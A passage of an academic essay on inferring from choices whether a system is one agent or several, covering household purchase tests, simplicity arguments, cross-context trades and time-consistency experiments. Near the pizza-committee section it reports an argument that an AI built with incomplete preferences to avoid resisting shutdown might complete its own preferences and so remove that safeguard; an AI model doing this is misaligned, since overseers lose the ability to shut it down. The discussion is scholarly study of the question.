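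If we change each 7 to a 3, the purchases rule out turn-taking but not agreement. The household now spends 3·3 + 1 + 1 = 11 each day, while each of the other baskets would have cost 7. Two members can't have taken turns, because one of them would have decided on two of the days and, again, each time passed up the other day's basket even though it was cheaper. But they might have agreed that one member gets everything on Monday, the other gets everything on Wednesday, and they split each good equally on Tuesday. Each member's share on Tuesday is worth 5.50, which is less than the 7 that their preferred basket would cost, so these purchases are consistent with an efficient agreement.

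Purchases can therefore distinguish members who take turns from members who decide together, but only by ruling out turn-taking. They can't rule out joint decisions in favour of turn-taking, because Cherchye and colleagues show that any purchases that fit turn-taking also fit an agreement in which both members' utilities have a positive weight on every occasion. Purchases also still can't distinguish turn-taking from a single agent with context-dependent utility.

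Deb (2010), in *An Efficient Nonparametric Test of the Collective Household Model*, examines whether K household members taking turns could have made a given set of purchases. They could have exactly when we can split the purchases into K groups, each of which fits a single utility function. Deb proves that checking this is NP-complete for any fixed K above one, and offers a fast approximate method.

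To test the method, Deb simulated 1,000 households, each with two deciders whose tastes were drawn at random. Each household made 100 purchases at random prices and incomes, and either decider was equally likely to make each purchase. The method sorted the purchases into two groups for 662 households, three for 159 and four for 4. The results of three and four are errors of approximation, since two groups would have been enough. For the remaining 175 households, all 100 purchases fitted one utility function, so nothing in them showed that there were two deciders. Deb's reported success rate of 83.7 per cent counts these households as successes, which is fair for a method that looks for the smallest number of groups.

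The test becomes easier if we compare baskets only directly and ignore chains of comparisons. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues, in *The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference for Collective Households*, turn this version into a colouring problem. We draw a dot for each purchase and join two dots if the household could have afforded each basket when it bought the other. Two members could have taken turns if we can colour the dots with two colours so that no line joins dots of the same colour. This is quick to check, because the colour of one dot fixes the colours of its neighbours, and so on along the lines. The three days in the example form a triangle, which needs three colours. For three or more members the problem is NP-complete again. Ignoring chains may make little difference in practice, since Smeulders and colleagues observe that most data that pass the direct test also pass the stricter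 one.

### Which differences between options count

The number of orderings we need depends on what we treat as one option. If the guest at tea cares about looking greedy, we can include in the description of each slice whether taking it looks greedy, and a single ordering then fits. Kalai and colleagues agree with Sen that we should do this whenever we know that our description leaves out something the chooser cares about, even if a few orderings would fit without it. They also accept his view that we can't tell whether choices are consistent from the choices alone.

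To keep such additions from explaining away every conflict, John Broome would treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers Rome to a mountaineering holiday because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences go round in a circle unless staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is a different option from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. Broome's rule lets us separate these options if avoiding cowardice is a good reason to prefer one to the other.

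This rule, unlike a cap on orderings, can give us reason to prefer one of our two descriptions. Coffee at night keeps people awake, so a rational agent may well rank it differently by day and by night. But suppose the drinks system takes coffee when the menu is printed in black ink and tea when it is printed in blue. If the colour of the ink gives no reason to prefer either drink, a single agent who chooses this way is irrational by Broome's standard. If there are two agents, both could be rational, because each has a fixed ordering and only the switching rule responds to the ink.

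That is a real argument for two agents, but it assumes that any agents involved are rational. Without this assumption, one irrational agent fits just as well. Many things that give people no reason to change their minds still affect what they choose, and we don't usually conclude that each person is two agents. The argument also depends on which reasons are good, and we can't settle that from the choices. Someone who thinks cowardice is no reason to avoid staying at home will have to call Maurice irrational or treat him as two agents.

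### Does simplicity favour one agent?

Kalai and colleagues admit that counting rationales is crude. Their account of the diner is appealing partly because the rule for switching between the two rationales is so simple. We can include the rule's simplicity by measuring the length of the whole description in bits, where each bit answers one yes-or-no question.

Suppose a restaurant has 20 dishes, and the diner follows one ordering when frog's legs are on the menu and another when they aren't. Twenty dishes have 20! orderings, so each of the diner's two takes about 61 bits to specify. Naming the dish that triggers the switch takes between 4 and 5 more bits. The total is about 127 bits, plus a short program that applies the orderings. A list of the diner's choices from all 1,048,575 possible menus would take more than three million bits.

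Comparing description lengths also gives a more sensible answer about the cake. With 20 slices, explaining the guest's choices takes five rationales, which need about 305 bits, plus a rule for switching between them. A single ordering needs about 61 bits, and the instruction to take the second best adds only a very short program. One guest with a slightly unusual rule is therefore a simpler explanation than five guests who take turns.

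But it doesn't help with the diner, because the same 127 bits could store either one agent's U(x, k) or two agents and a switching rule. The program that turns one description into the other is short, and it stays the same length however many dishes and menus there are. If each conversion takes at most c bits, then

|L₁ − L₂| ≤ c,

where L₁ is the length of the shortest one-agent description and L₂ that of the shortest description with several agents.

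The constant c might still matter. Simplicity is commonly turned into probability by halving a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit, so a difference of 10 bits would mean odds of about 1,000 to 1 for the shorter description. But which description is shorter may depend on the programming language. A built-in command for creating agents could make the several-agent description shorter, and built-in tables could do the same for the one-agent description. Observing more choices within each context wouldn't correct for this.

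The one-agent description has fewer agents than the two-agent description, but its agent has a more complicated utility function. Someone who calls it simpler because it has fewer agents is counting agents instead of bits, and needs a reason to count agents in particular.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify preferences, even when we know how many agents there are. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which records what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Because they allow the planner to be irrational, many different pairs produce the same behaviour. For example, we can negate every number in the Day and Night table and have the system always take the drink with the lowest number. Or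 we can negate only the Night column, which gives us a Day agent that always gets its favourite drink and a Night agent that always gets its least favourite. The planner can also ignore the rewards and reproduce the behaviour directly, so the rewards can all be zero.

None of these strange pairs needs to be much longer than the shortest description of the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the pair we would recognise as correct is probably longer, because it also separates what someone wants from the mistakes they make. They conclude that we have to add assumptions about people's preferences that we can't get from their behaviour.

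Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that the shortest description of the behaviour might use the correct pair. Perhaps the most compact way to reproduce what someone does is to write down what they want and how they reason, and then work out the result. A strange pair would then be longer, because it would have to include all of this and something more. Kokotajlo also compared the problem to separating the laws of physics from the initial conditions of the universe, where similar reasoning would seem to show that we can't find the laws by favouring simplicity.

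His reply shows that the strange pairs need not be the shortest, but whether the correct pair is the shortest depends on how people work, and no general method can find the shortest program. If he is right, we might at least be able to use simplicity to infer that the system really likes tea at night and isn't a coffee lover that keeps choosing badly. But the shortest program could contain both columns of the table, and we could still read them as one agent's preferences or as two agents'.

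## Choices that trade one context against another

The trader who comes back on Wednesday to bid for Tuesday's ball learns something that trading only on Tuesday could not reveal, because this offer trades one context against another. A single agent that cares about both contexts needs an exchange rate between them to answer it. Context-bound agents don't, because each can ignore the other's context.

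### Two refused offers

Suppose that at noon the drinks system can set a jar of tea to steep until midnight. Doing the work lowers its daytime utility by 2, as much as drinking water instead of coffee would, and the steeped tea raises its nighttime utility by 5. At midnight it can set coffee to steep until the next noon, which lowers its nighttime utility by 2 and raises its daytime utility by 5.

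We can first work out what a single agent would do if its utility depends only on the outcome context and adds up across contexts. It values any change at

w_D · (change by day) + w_N · (change by night),

where w_D and w_N are positive weights. Their ratio, w_D/w_N, is its exchange rate between the contexts. If it refuses the noon offer, then −2w_D + 5w_N is below 0, so w_D/w_N is above 2.5. If it refuses the midnight offer, then 5w_D − 2w_N is below 0, so w_D/w_N is below 0.4. No ratio can be both.

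| Noon offer | Midnight offer | Ratio w_D/w_N that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | Between 0.4 and 2.5 |
| Refuses | Accepts | Above 2.5 |
| Accepts | Refuses | Below 0.4 |
| Refuses | Refuses | None |

A Day agent and a Night agent who each care only about their own context would refuse both offers, even though accepting both would leave each 3 better off. So refusing both is consistent with two agents and rules out a single agent of this kind.

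We can use this test without knowing how daytime utility compares with night-time utility. If we multiply the Night column by 50, the noon offer loses 2 in the Day column and gains 250 in the Night column, while the midnight offer loses 100 in the Night column and gains 5 in the Day column. Refusing both would require a ratio above 125 and below 20, which is still impossible. In general, no ratio is consistent with refusing both offers if the product of the two gains is at least as large as the product of the two losses. Rescaling one column multiplies both products by the same number, so it doesn't change which is larger.

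Accepting both offers is much weaker evidence, because it fits two agents who return each other's favours as well as one agent with a ratio between 0.4 and 2.5. If Night will stop helping as soon as Day does, Day gives up 2 now for a chance of getting 5 at the next noon. That is worthwhile for a selfish Day agent whenever the arrangement has more than a 40 per cent chance of lasting until then.

The test also assumes that utility adds up across contexts. A single agent might instead want its day and night to be equally good, and value the pair by whichever has the lower utility. If it starts with 0 in each, either job alone takes the lower figure to −2, so it refuses. It would accept the two jobs as a package, which gives it 3 in each context. But Day and Night would each accept the package too, so we can't use it to work out how many agents there are.

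A single agent may also refuse both offers because it is impatient. If it multiplies the value of anything by 0.3 for each half-day of delay, it refuses the noon and midnight offers because 5 · 0.3 is only 1.5. We can avoid this problem by making both offers about the same Wednesday. At noon on Monday, the system can give up 2 at noon on Wednesday to gain 5 at midnight on Wednesday. At midnight on Monday, it can give up 2 at midnight on Wednesday to gain 5 at noon on Wednesday. An agent that discounts at a constant rate has one exchange rate between those two hours, however impatient it is, so it can't refuse both.

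Finally, between the two choices, the system must not learn anything that changes the weights. A single agent could sensibly refuse both offers if it thought at noon that it would probably sleep through Wednesday night, but heard by midnight that it would probably sleep through Wednesday's daytime instead.

### Making one function fit again

We can keep the one-agent description by letting utility depend on the choice context as well. Suppose the system gives day a weight of 1 and night a weight of 0 when it chooses at noon, and the reverse when it chooses at midnight. Then a single function U(x, k, j), where k is the outcome context and j is the choice context, fits the double refusal perfectly.

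But this function is the Day agent's utility when j is held at noon and the Night agent's when j is held at midnight. This repeats the translation for within-context choices, with the choice context as the index, and only renames the two agents. If the weights can vary freely enough, the function could fit any pattern of acceptances and refusals, so no test result could count against it.

Some dependence on the choice context is more than a renaming. A person might give full weight to whatever is happening now and 0.3 to everything later, whichever hour it is. This short rule accounts for both choices, and it leads to a prediction that doesn't follow from assuming two selfish agents. On Monday, both of Wednesday's hours are "later", so this person would accept both of Wednesday's offers.

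Economists face a closely related problem when they try to infer beliefs from choices. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) points out that every proposed solution fails if utility may vary with the chosen act as well as with the state of the world, because the original ambiguity then returns for each act. In *Expected Utility in 3D* (2021), Baccelli treats this dependence on the act as a further dimension along which infinitely many descriptions fit the same preferences. He excludes it by assumption and remarks that it doesn't seem to have a clear interpretation. Dependence on the choice context is harder to dismiss because it has an obvious interpretation, which is that a different agent is in charge.

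### Choosing which context to be in

Most of what economists know about exchange rates between contexts comes from work on state-dependent utility, where the context is the state of the world. State-dependent utility matters for insurance on things that money can't replace, such as health and heirlooms, because a payment may be worth more or less to someone who has lost them.

When the drinks system had to fix a plan before knowing whether it would wake by day or by night, its choices between plans could not separate how likely it thought night was from how much it cared about night. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, set out exactly what such choices do reveal. If the choices meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, they fix the products

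w(x, s) = p(s) · u(x, s),

where p(s) is the probability of state s and u(x, s) is the utility of prize x in that state. We can still multiply all the products by one positive number, and we can add a separate constant in each state. Choices made within contexts left us free to choose a separate multiplier for each context, so choices between plans add real information. They are also enough for the double-refusal test, which uses only these products.

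To separate the probabilities from the utilities, Karni and Schmeidler add a second ranking, of pairs such as "coffee by day" and "tea at night", and of lotteries between such pairs. Suppose the system's choices between plans give a product of probability and utility of 0.5 for coffee by day, 1.5 for tea at night, and 0 for the worst drink at each hour. Suppose also that the system is indifferent between being awake by day and being awake at night if it gets the worst drink either way, and indifferent between coffee by day and tea at night. Then coffee by day and tea at night have the same utility, say 2. Dividing the products by 2 gives probabilities of ¼ for day and ¾ for night.

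It might instead be indifferent between coffee by day and a lottery that gives a one-third chance of tea at night and otherwise the worst night-time drink. Then tea at night is worth 6, and both divisions give ¼. Since probabilities add up to 1, day and night must be equally likely. The same choices between plans therefore support different probabilities, depending on the second ranking.

The second ranking also fixes the levels of the columns relative to each other. We can still add a constant to every utility, but it has to be the same in every state. Adding 1,000 to the Night column alone would now change the system's behaviour, because the system would then rather be awake at night with any drink than by day with its favourite. We can observe this preference directly if the system can set its own alarm clock.

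Karni and Schmeidler's consistency axiom requires the two rankings to agree about prizes within each state. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) uses a different system, which links the agent's actual preferences to those it would have under a hypothetical probability distribution. But *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) argues that because this distribution is arbitrary, the system does not guarantee a unique probability for the agent.

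Some of the comparisons in the second ranking are hard to turn into real choices. In Karni and Schmeidler's example, a football fan has to rank watching a match in the stadium in the rain against watching it at home in sunshine, but the fan can't choose the weather. They respond that people often change the probabilities of different states by what they do. For example, a traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land changes the probabilities of living for different lengths of time. Economists call this "moral hazard", and *Moral Hazard and Conditional Preferences* (Drèze and Rustichini, 1995) studies a version in which agents choose which event will occur.

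The economist Jacques Drèze, who began working on the problem in his 1958 doctoral thesis, shows how even limited influence over which context occurs can reveal the exchange rate between utility in one context and utility in another. Suppose that opening the curtains raises the system's chance of waking by day from ¼ to ½, and that an upgrade replaces tea with coffee by day and water with tea at night. On the original table, the upgrade adds 1 by day or by night, so it is worth 1 whether the curtains are open or closed. If utility at night counted three times as much, the upgrade would be worth ¼ · 1 + ¾ · 3 = 2.5 with the curtains closed and ½ · 1 + ½ · 3 = 2 with them open. An observer can therefore look for upgrades whose worth doesn't depend on the curtains and infer that they add the same amount by day and by night. This works only if opening the curtains doesn't also change how much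 the system likes each drink.

With more contexts, the observer needs more varied choices. Drèze's example is a sailor who wants to cross from Bermuda to the Azores and may meet no storm, a storm that does minor damage, or a storm that breaks his mast. Taking on a crew changes the odds between minor damage and a broken mast, but not the chance of a storm. Waiting for tomorrow's forecast changes what he believes about the storm. The observer can recover all his exchange rates from the two choices together, but not from either alone. Drèze concedes that the conditions for recovering every rate are unlikely to hold in many situations.

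For people who don't maximise expected utility, Baccelli shows that influence over the states isn't always needed. A very cautious system might be unsure whether its chance of waking by day is ¼ or ½, and judge each plan by whichever chance makes that plan look worse. It then applies different probabilities to different plans, and an observer can use this much as Drèze uses the crew and the forecast.

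Some outcomes exist in only one context, which makes direct comparison harder still. In an example by the statistician Leonard Savage, a cook must decide whether to add a sixth egg, which may be rotten, to an omelette. Savage's theory requires an act that yields a good six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu, in *Context-dependent Utilities*, avoid this by letting the utility of an outcome depend on the states in which it occurs. Their construction needs only two outcomes that are available in every state, and it gives one a utility of 1 and the other 0 in every state. This produces an exchange rate between contexts, but only because the construction treats each of those two outcomes as having the same value in every context.

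All of this work starts from a single ranking of plans, so it measures the exchange rate of whoever ranks them. If Day ranks the plans, we learn how much Day cares about Night. To find out whether Day and Night are one agent, we would have to ask for the ranking again at midnight and compare the two exchange rates. The double-refusal test makes this comparison with just two offers.

### Splitting one player into several

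Game theorists often split one player into several. In Reinhard Selten's "agent form" of a game, a separate agent acts in each situation where the player might have to choose, and all of that player's agents receive the player's payoff. John Harsanyi's "types" do something similar for players with private information. We can treat a card player who may hold a strong or a weak hand as two types, one for each hand, that each decide how to play.

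Splitting a card player into types, one for each hand, usually makes no difference to what the player does. With the opponents' strategies fixed, the player's expected payoff is the average of the payoffs from each hand, weighted by the hand's probability. What the player does with a strong hand doesn't change the payoff from a weak one, so the best overall plan is also the best plan for each type separately. For the same reason, choices within contexts couldn't separate our two descriptions.

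The split does matter when choices in different situations affect each other. Suppose the drinks system orders its supplies twice a day, at noon and at midnight. It has always used an old supplier but could switch to a better one. Each supplier delivers only if it gets both orders. Day and Night have the same payoffs, as follows.

| | Night keeps the old supplier | Night switches |
|---|---|---|
| Day keeps the old supplier | 1 | 0 |
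| Day switches | 0 | 3 |

If both agents keep the old supplier, neither can gain by switching alone, because the payoff would fall from 1 to 0. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, and Rapsch (2025), in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, notes that an equilibrium can be bad for everyone. If q is the chance that Night will switch, Day's expected payoff is 3q if it switches and 1 − q if it stays, so it switches only if q is above ¼. Two agents who each expect the other to keep the old supplier can stay at 1 indefinitely. A single planner would compare all four combinations and switch both orders.

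Day and Night are stuck because neither can choose the whole plan, even though they want exactly the same thing here. A system stuck at 1 is therefore evidence against a single planner, but not against a single set of preferences. It might even be one forgetful agent that reconsiders one habit at a time.

This evidence is also easy to lose. If Night can see Day's order before placing its own, it will switch whenever Day has switched, since 3 is better than 0. Day can work this out and switch first. Seeing Day's choice would not have the same effect with the steeped drinks, because a selfish Night agent that finds a jar of tea at midnight will drink it and still have no immediate reason to prepare coffee for Day.

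### When an agreement turns two agents into one

Suppose Day and Night can make binding agreements about the steeped drinks. The four possible results, with Day's gain first, are (0, 0) if neither does a job, (−2, 5) if only Day does one, (5, −2) if only Night does, and (3, 3) if both do. Both would prefer (3, 3) to the (0, 0) they get without an agreement.

Once Day and Night agree, their choices maximise a single weighted sum, w_D · (Day's gain) + w_N · (Night's gain). This sum is highest at (3, 3) for every ratio w_D/w_N between 0.4 and 2.5, the same range we found for a single agent who accepts both offers.

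This is true of efficient agreements in general, if the agents maximise expected utility, share the same beliefs and can agree to lotteries. We can plot each result they could reach as a point, with Day's utility across and Night's upwards. A lottery between two results lies on the straight line joining them, so the points form a shape without dents. If an agreement is efficient, no point is better for one agent without being worse for the other, so the agreement lies on the upper right-hand edge. We can then draw a straight line that touches the shape there without cutting into it. The line's slope gives a non-negative weight for each agent's utility, and the agreement maximises the weighted sum.

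If the agents settle on fixed weights and use them for every later choice, they pass all the tests so far. They won't refuse both offers or stay with the worse supplier. The tests can therefore detect two agents only if they don't cooperate well enough.

The weights do have to stay fixed. Household members' bargaining weights may change with their circumstances. A couple whose weights change between two purchases may again behave in ways that no single agent would.

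The weights can change even under a permanent agreement if Day and Night have different beliefs. Suppose Day thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and Night thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. Both will like an agreement that favours Day if it rains and Night if it stays dry, because each expects to do well from it. If they start with equal weights and each uses its own probabilities, Day's utility counts four times as much as Night's if it rains, and the reverse is true if it stays dry. An observer who didn't know about the two forecasts could describe the pair as one agent with a state-dependent utility, one that trades Day's interests against Night's at a rate that depends on the weather.

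### The pizza committee

The AI researcher John Wentworth first argued that a financial market of traders who each maximise a utility function can avoid exploitation without maximising one itself, and that any system like this can be described as a committee of "subagents" with vetoes. He later changed his mind, and in *Why Not Subagents?* he and David Lorell argue that such a committee has a reason to turn itself into a single utility maximiser.

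Their example is a pair of friends who have to share a pizza and value the toppings as follows.

| | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

John and David hold one pizza and receive random offers to swap it for another. They swap only if both prefer the new one. They would swap mushroom for pepperoni, but John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They also won't make either of those swaps in reverse, so as a pair they have incomplete preferences. If we gave the same utility to any two toppings they won't swap in either direction, mushroom would equal anchovy and anchovy would equal pepperoni, so mushroom would equal pepperoni. That contradicts their willingness to swap mushroom for pepperoni.

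The committee's members act together rather than taking turns, but we can still describe the committee as one agent whose context is the pizza it already holds. This agent's utility U(x, k) ranks topping x above the current topping k exactly when the committee would make the swap. We therefore can't tell from the swaps whether there are two friends with vetoes or one person who is attached to the current pizza. We also can't tell how many members the committee has, because adding a copy of David as a third member would leave the swaps unchanged.

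Wentworth and Lorell argue that John and David could make a deal before the offers arrive. John could give up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy if David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Together, these swaps would turn some mushroom pizzas into pepperoni, which they both prefer to mushroom.

Whether this helps both of them depends on how often each offer comes. Suppose they start with mushroom or anchovy, with equal probability, and then get a single offer, which is anchovy with probability 0.2, pepperoni with 0.6 and cheese with 0.2. The first row below gives their chances of ending up with each topping if they keep their vetoes, and the second gives the chances if both give up the vetoes in question. Giving them up leaves David worse off because his chance of ending up with anchovy falls too much.

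| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Both give them up | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| John gives his up, David has a one-in-three chance of doing so | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. As soon as the friends sign the contract, they draw a random number to decide whether David gives up his veto. If the chance that he gives it up is one in three, the overall probability of anchovy stays the same and a probability of 0.1 moves from mushroom to pepperoni. Each friend gains 0.1 on average.

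After the draw, they act like a single agent. If David has given up his veto, their ranking is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Adding their utilities with equal weights gives the same ranking, with values of 8, 5, 4, 3 and 0. If David has kept his veto, they still won't swap anchovy for pepperoni or pepperoni for anchovy, but we can now give those two toppings the same utility without contradicting any other swap.

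Wentworth and Lorell also apply the argument to AI. The philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, such a system might have a reason to complete its own preferences, which could remove the safeguard.

Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as an intuitive sketch and list several problems with it. One is that the friends look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. The friends would refuse to swap pepperoni for mushroom even if vegetarians nearby were offering sausage pizzas in exchange for mushroom ones. If the friends looked ahead throughout, the value of a mushroom pizza would depend on how many vegetarians were around and how much time was left to trade. The contract would then need to specify how to respond to changing circumstances, not just a fixed ranking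 of toppings. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or the process that trains an AI system might do the looking ahead instead. That could work, but the subagents' own incentives would no longer explain why they merge.

The friends might also fail to reach an agreement. Many contracts could make both better off, and they may disagree about which to sign or expect different offers. Wentworth and Lorell say that most economists think no single utility function describes real markets, and ask why nobody has become rich by arranging the missing contracts. Perhaps finding and enforcing those contracts costs more than they are worth. If so, several agents could stay separate for a long time, and their unclaimed gains would be evidence that they are separate.

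Context-bound agents also have more trouble making a binding agreement than the friends do, because they are never in charge at the same time. John and David can sign an agreement together, but if Day steeps the tea at noon and leaves a note asking for coffee, Night can drink the tea and ignore the note. An agreement between Day and Night needs something that neither can undo later, such as a timed lock or an owner who enforces it. When the system asks at noon for the tea to be locked away until morning, it is trying to get such a lock, though only for Day's benefit. Experimenters have offered people similar ways to restrict their own later choices.

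## Experiments on people: time, temptation and memory

Dates are convenient contexts because an experimenter can ask someone to plan for next month, wait, and then ask the same person again. A single agent that cares about the whole month should stick to its plan unless it learns something new. If a separate agent is in charge each day, next month's agents may reject the plan made today.

### Stationary, invariant and consistent

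Suppose that today someone chooses $100 now over $103 in a week, but also chooses $103 in five weeks over $100 in four. These choices don't conflict. A single agent whose utility for money depends on the date, perhaps because rent is due this week, could make both and still wait for the $103 when week 4 comes. The choices therefore don't show that the person will change their mind when the $100 is available immediately.

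*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) separates the possibilities with three questions, each asking how much money a week later would be just as good as $100.

| Answer | Date of asking | Payments compared |
|---|---|---|
| x | Week 0 | $100 in week 0, or x in week 1 |
| y | Week 0 | $100 in week 4, or y in week 5 |
| z | Week 4 | $100 in week 4, or z in week 5 |

Preferences are stationary if, on any given date, the ranking of two payments depends only on the amounts and the time between them, so x = y. They are time invariant if the ranking depends on the delay from the date of asking but not on the calendar date, so x = z. They are time consistent if the ranking of two dated payments is the same whenever we ask, so y = z. If any two of these equations hold, so does the third, and Halevy proves the same for the properties themselves. An experimenter who runs only one session and finds that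 x and y differ must therefore assume time invariance to predict a change of mind.

Time consistency is the property that bears on the number of agents. The answers y and z concern the same outcome contexts, weeks 4 and 5, and differ only in the choice context. A single agent whose utility depends only on the outcome context will give y = z, but a week-0 agent and a week-4 agent with different utilities may give different answers. A single agent may also change its choice if it learns something new in the meantime. For example, it may plan to wait for the larger payment, knowing that it might choose differently if its car breaks down, and then take the $100 in week 4 because the car has broken down.

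Stationarity is a much less natural requirement. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a person whose preferences about wine violate it, even though that person and their future self agree about whether to have wine on day 10.

Time consistency doesn't show that there is only one agent, either. Millner and Heal's *Collective Intertemporal Choice* argues that a group's preferences can be time consistent if they are not time invariant. For example, two people who discount the future at different rates might agree in week 0 on how much each person's utility counts on each date, and keep to the agreement. They would then give y = z, just as Day and Night pass our other tests once they have a binding agreement with fixed weights.

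### Asking students twice

Halevy put the three questions to first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. On each line of a list, a student chose between $100 and a payment a week later, which rose from $99 to $110 in steps of a dollar. Halevy took the line where the student switched to the later payment as the answer. The students attended weekly tutorials anyway, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort. Four weeks later, the students chose again between payments in weeks 4 and 5, without seeing their earlier choices. A coin toss decided whether the earlier or the later choices counted.

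Of the 149 students who began, 130 completed both sessions, and Halevy analysed the answers of 117. Some students might have repeated their answers to hedge against the coin toss, so he ran the experiment again with a new group and analysed the answers of 59 of them. These students didn't know that they would face the same choice again, and only their later choices counted.

| Answers | Main experiment | Second experiment |
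|---|---|---|
| All three equal | 41 | 22 |
| Only y = z (time consistent) | 15 | 3 |
| Only x = y (stationary) | 25 | 12 |
| Only x = z (time invariant) | 12 | 6 |
| All three different | 24 | 16 |
| Total | 117 | 59 |

In the main experiment, 56 of the 117 students, or 48 per cent, were time consistent. The share rises to almost 60 per cent if we ignore differences of $1, which may only reflect the steps in the list. From a single session, we would have wrongly predicted that the 15 students in the second row would change their minds and that the 25 in the third row would not.

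Of the 61 students who changed their minds, 37 became less patient as the payments came closer and 24 became more patient, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This result is weak support for the popular idea that a self who cares mostly about the present takes over when a reward is near.

Lack of cash may explain some of the changes. On at least one of the $100 lists with an immediate payment, 25 students took the immediate payment on every line, even when they could have had $110 a week later. Of the 37 students who became less patient, 18 were in this group. A single agent who unexpectedly ran out of money by week 4 would respond to that news too. Excluding these 25 students, the time-consistent share is 55 per cent, but 41 of the remaining 92 students still changed their minds.

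The consistent students' choices are ambiguous as well. Halevy notes that a student who remembered their earlier answers could have used them as a private commitment. He would classify that student as time consistent, even if they would have chosen differently in week 4 without the memory.

### Work and the offer of commitment

People don't have to spend money when they receive it, so choices about payments may reveal little about when people want to enjoy things. In *Working Over Time* (working paper 2013, journal article 2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger avoid this problem by studying work. They recruited 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, for a seven-week study. Participants copied rows of blurry Greek letters and cleared lines in the computer game Tetris, and each task took a little under a minute.

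In week 1, participants divided each job between weeks 2 and 3. They could do up to 50 tasks in week 2, and each task they put off added between half a task and one and a half tasks to week 3. In week 2, they divided the same work again. The experimenters then picked one of the divisions at random, with a 90 per cent chance of picking one made in week 2, and the participants had to carry it out. Everyone who finished the study received $100 in week 7, so these choices did not affect their pay.

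In week 1, the 80 participants in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2, but when week 2 arrived they assigned 24.1, about 9 per cent fewer.

Economists often model this behaviour with a number β, called the present-bias parameter. The person gives full weight to costs today and multiplies all later costs by β. For example, suppose doing e tasks in a day has a cost of e², and someone has to divide 50 tasks between two days. A week in advance, both days' costs are multiplied by β, so it makes no difference and the best plan is 25 tasks on each day. On the first day, the person minimises

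e² + β(50 − e)²,

which gives e = 50β/(1 + β). Augenblick and colleagues estimate that β is about 0.89 for work, so e would be about 23.5. They also had the participants divide money between dates, and there β was about 0.97, much closer to the value of 1 that a time-consistent person would have.

One agent following this rule would divide the work in these two ways, and so would a succession of agents who each care somewhat less about the others' work than about their own.

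In week 4 the participants began another round, and the experimenters offered them a form of commitment. They could choose whether the 90 per cent chance went to the division they made that day or the one they would make a week later. When the choice was free, 47 of the 80 favoured the earlier division. When commitment cost 25 cents, 91 per cent preferred to keep their flexibility.

If all 80 participants had tossed coins, a split at least as uneven as 47 to 33 would occur about one time in seven. But the choice of commitment was related to earlier behaviour, which coin tosses wouldn't explain. When participants divided their week-2 work again in the first round, those who later chose commitment cut it by an average of 3.6 tasks, and the others by 0.9. This suggests that some participants expected to disagree with their later choices and wanted to limit those choices.

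The size of present bias may depend on how likely a choice is to be carried out. Lucas Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found far greater present bias when the consequence was certain as well as immediate. Experiments that pick one of several choices at random to carry out may therefore underestimate how much people disagree with their earlier plans.

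### What people learn between the choices

All these experiments rely on the assumption that, between choices, participants learned nothing that would lead a single agent to change its plan. But within a week, a participant could catch a cold or be assigned an essay, and either could change the plan. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show how much the conclusions depend on this assumption.

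They discuss an earlier experiment in which about half the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only about 20 per cent chose one on the day. Most of the people who switched did so in favour of the unhealthy snack, which looks like a tempted self taking over. But suppose everyone has a one-in-five chance of feeling overfed on the day. The healthy snack is then worth 5 more to them than the unhealthy one. Otherwise, the unhealthy snack is worth 1 more. For someone who doesn't yet know how they will feel, the unhealthy snack's average advantage is

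0.8 · 1 − 0.2 · 5 = −0.2,

so they choose the healthy snack in advance. Now suppose 38 per cent of people don't know how they will feel and the other 62 per cent do. In advance, all of the 38 per cent and a fifth of the 62 per cent choose the healthy snack, which makes about 50 per cent. On the day, only the 20 per cent who feel overfed choose it. About 30 per cent of people have switched to the unhealthy snack and nobody has switched the other way, yet every one of them is a single, time-consistent agent.

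Strack and Taubinsky consider options that lie along a line, such as the number of tasks to do today. They assume that each person has a favourite number on the day and likes other numbers less the further they are from it in either direction. They prove that, if we also know the person's complete ranking in advance, the person's choices rule out a time-consistent agent only if the person ranks some pair of options one way in advance and always, not just usually, the other way on the day. They know of no experiment of this kind in which people always changed their minds.

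Their result also makes β hard to measure. They imagine someone who plans to do half the work on the first day but does 45 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. They can fit the same data with a β as low as 0.15 or as high as 8.17 by changing their assumptions about what this person learns between the choices, how the burden of work on one day is related to the burden on the other, and how steeply that burden rises with effort. A β above 1 would mean the person cares more about the future than the present.

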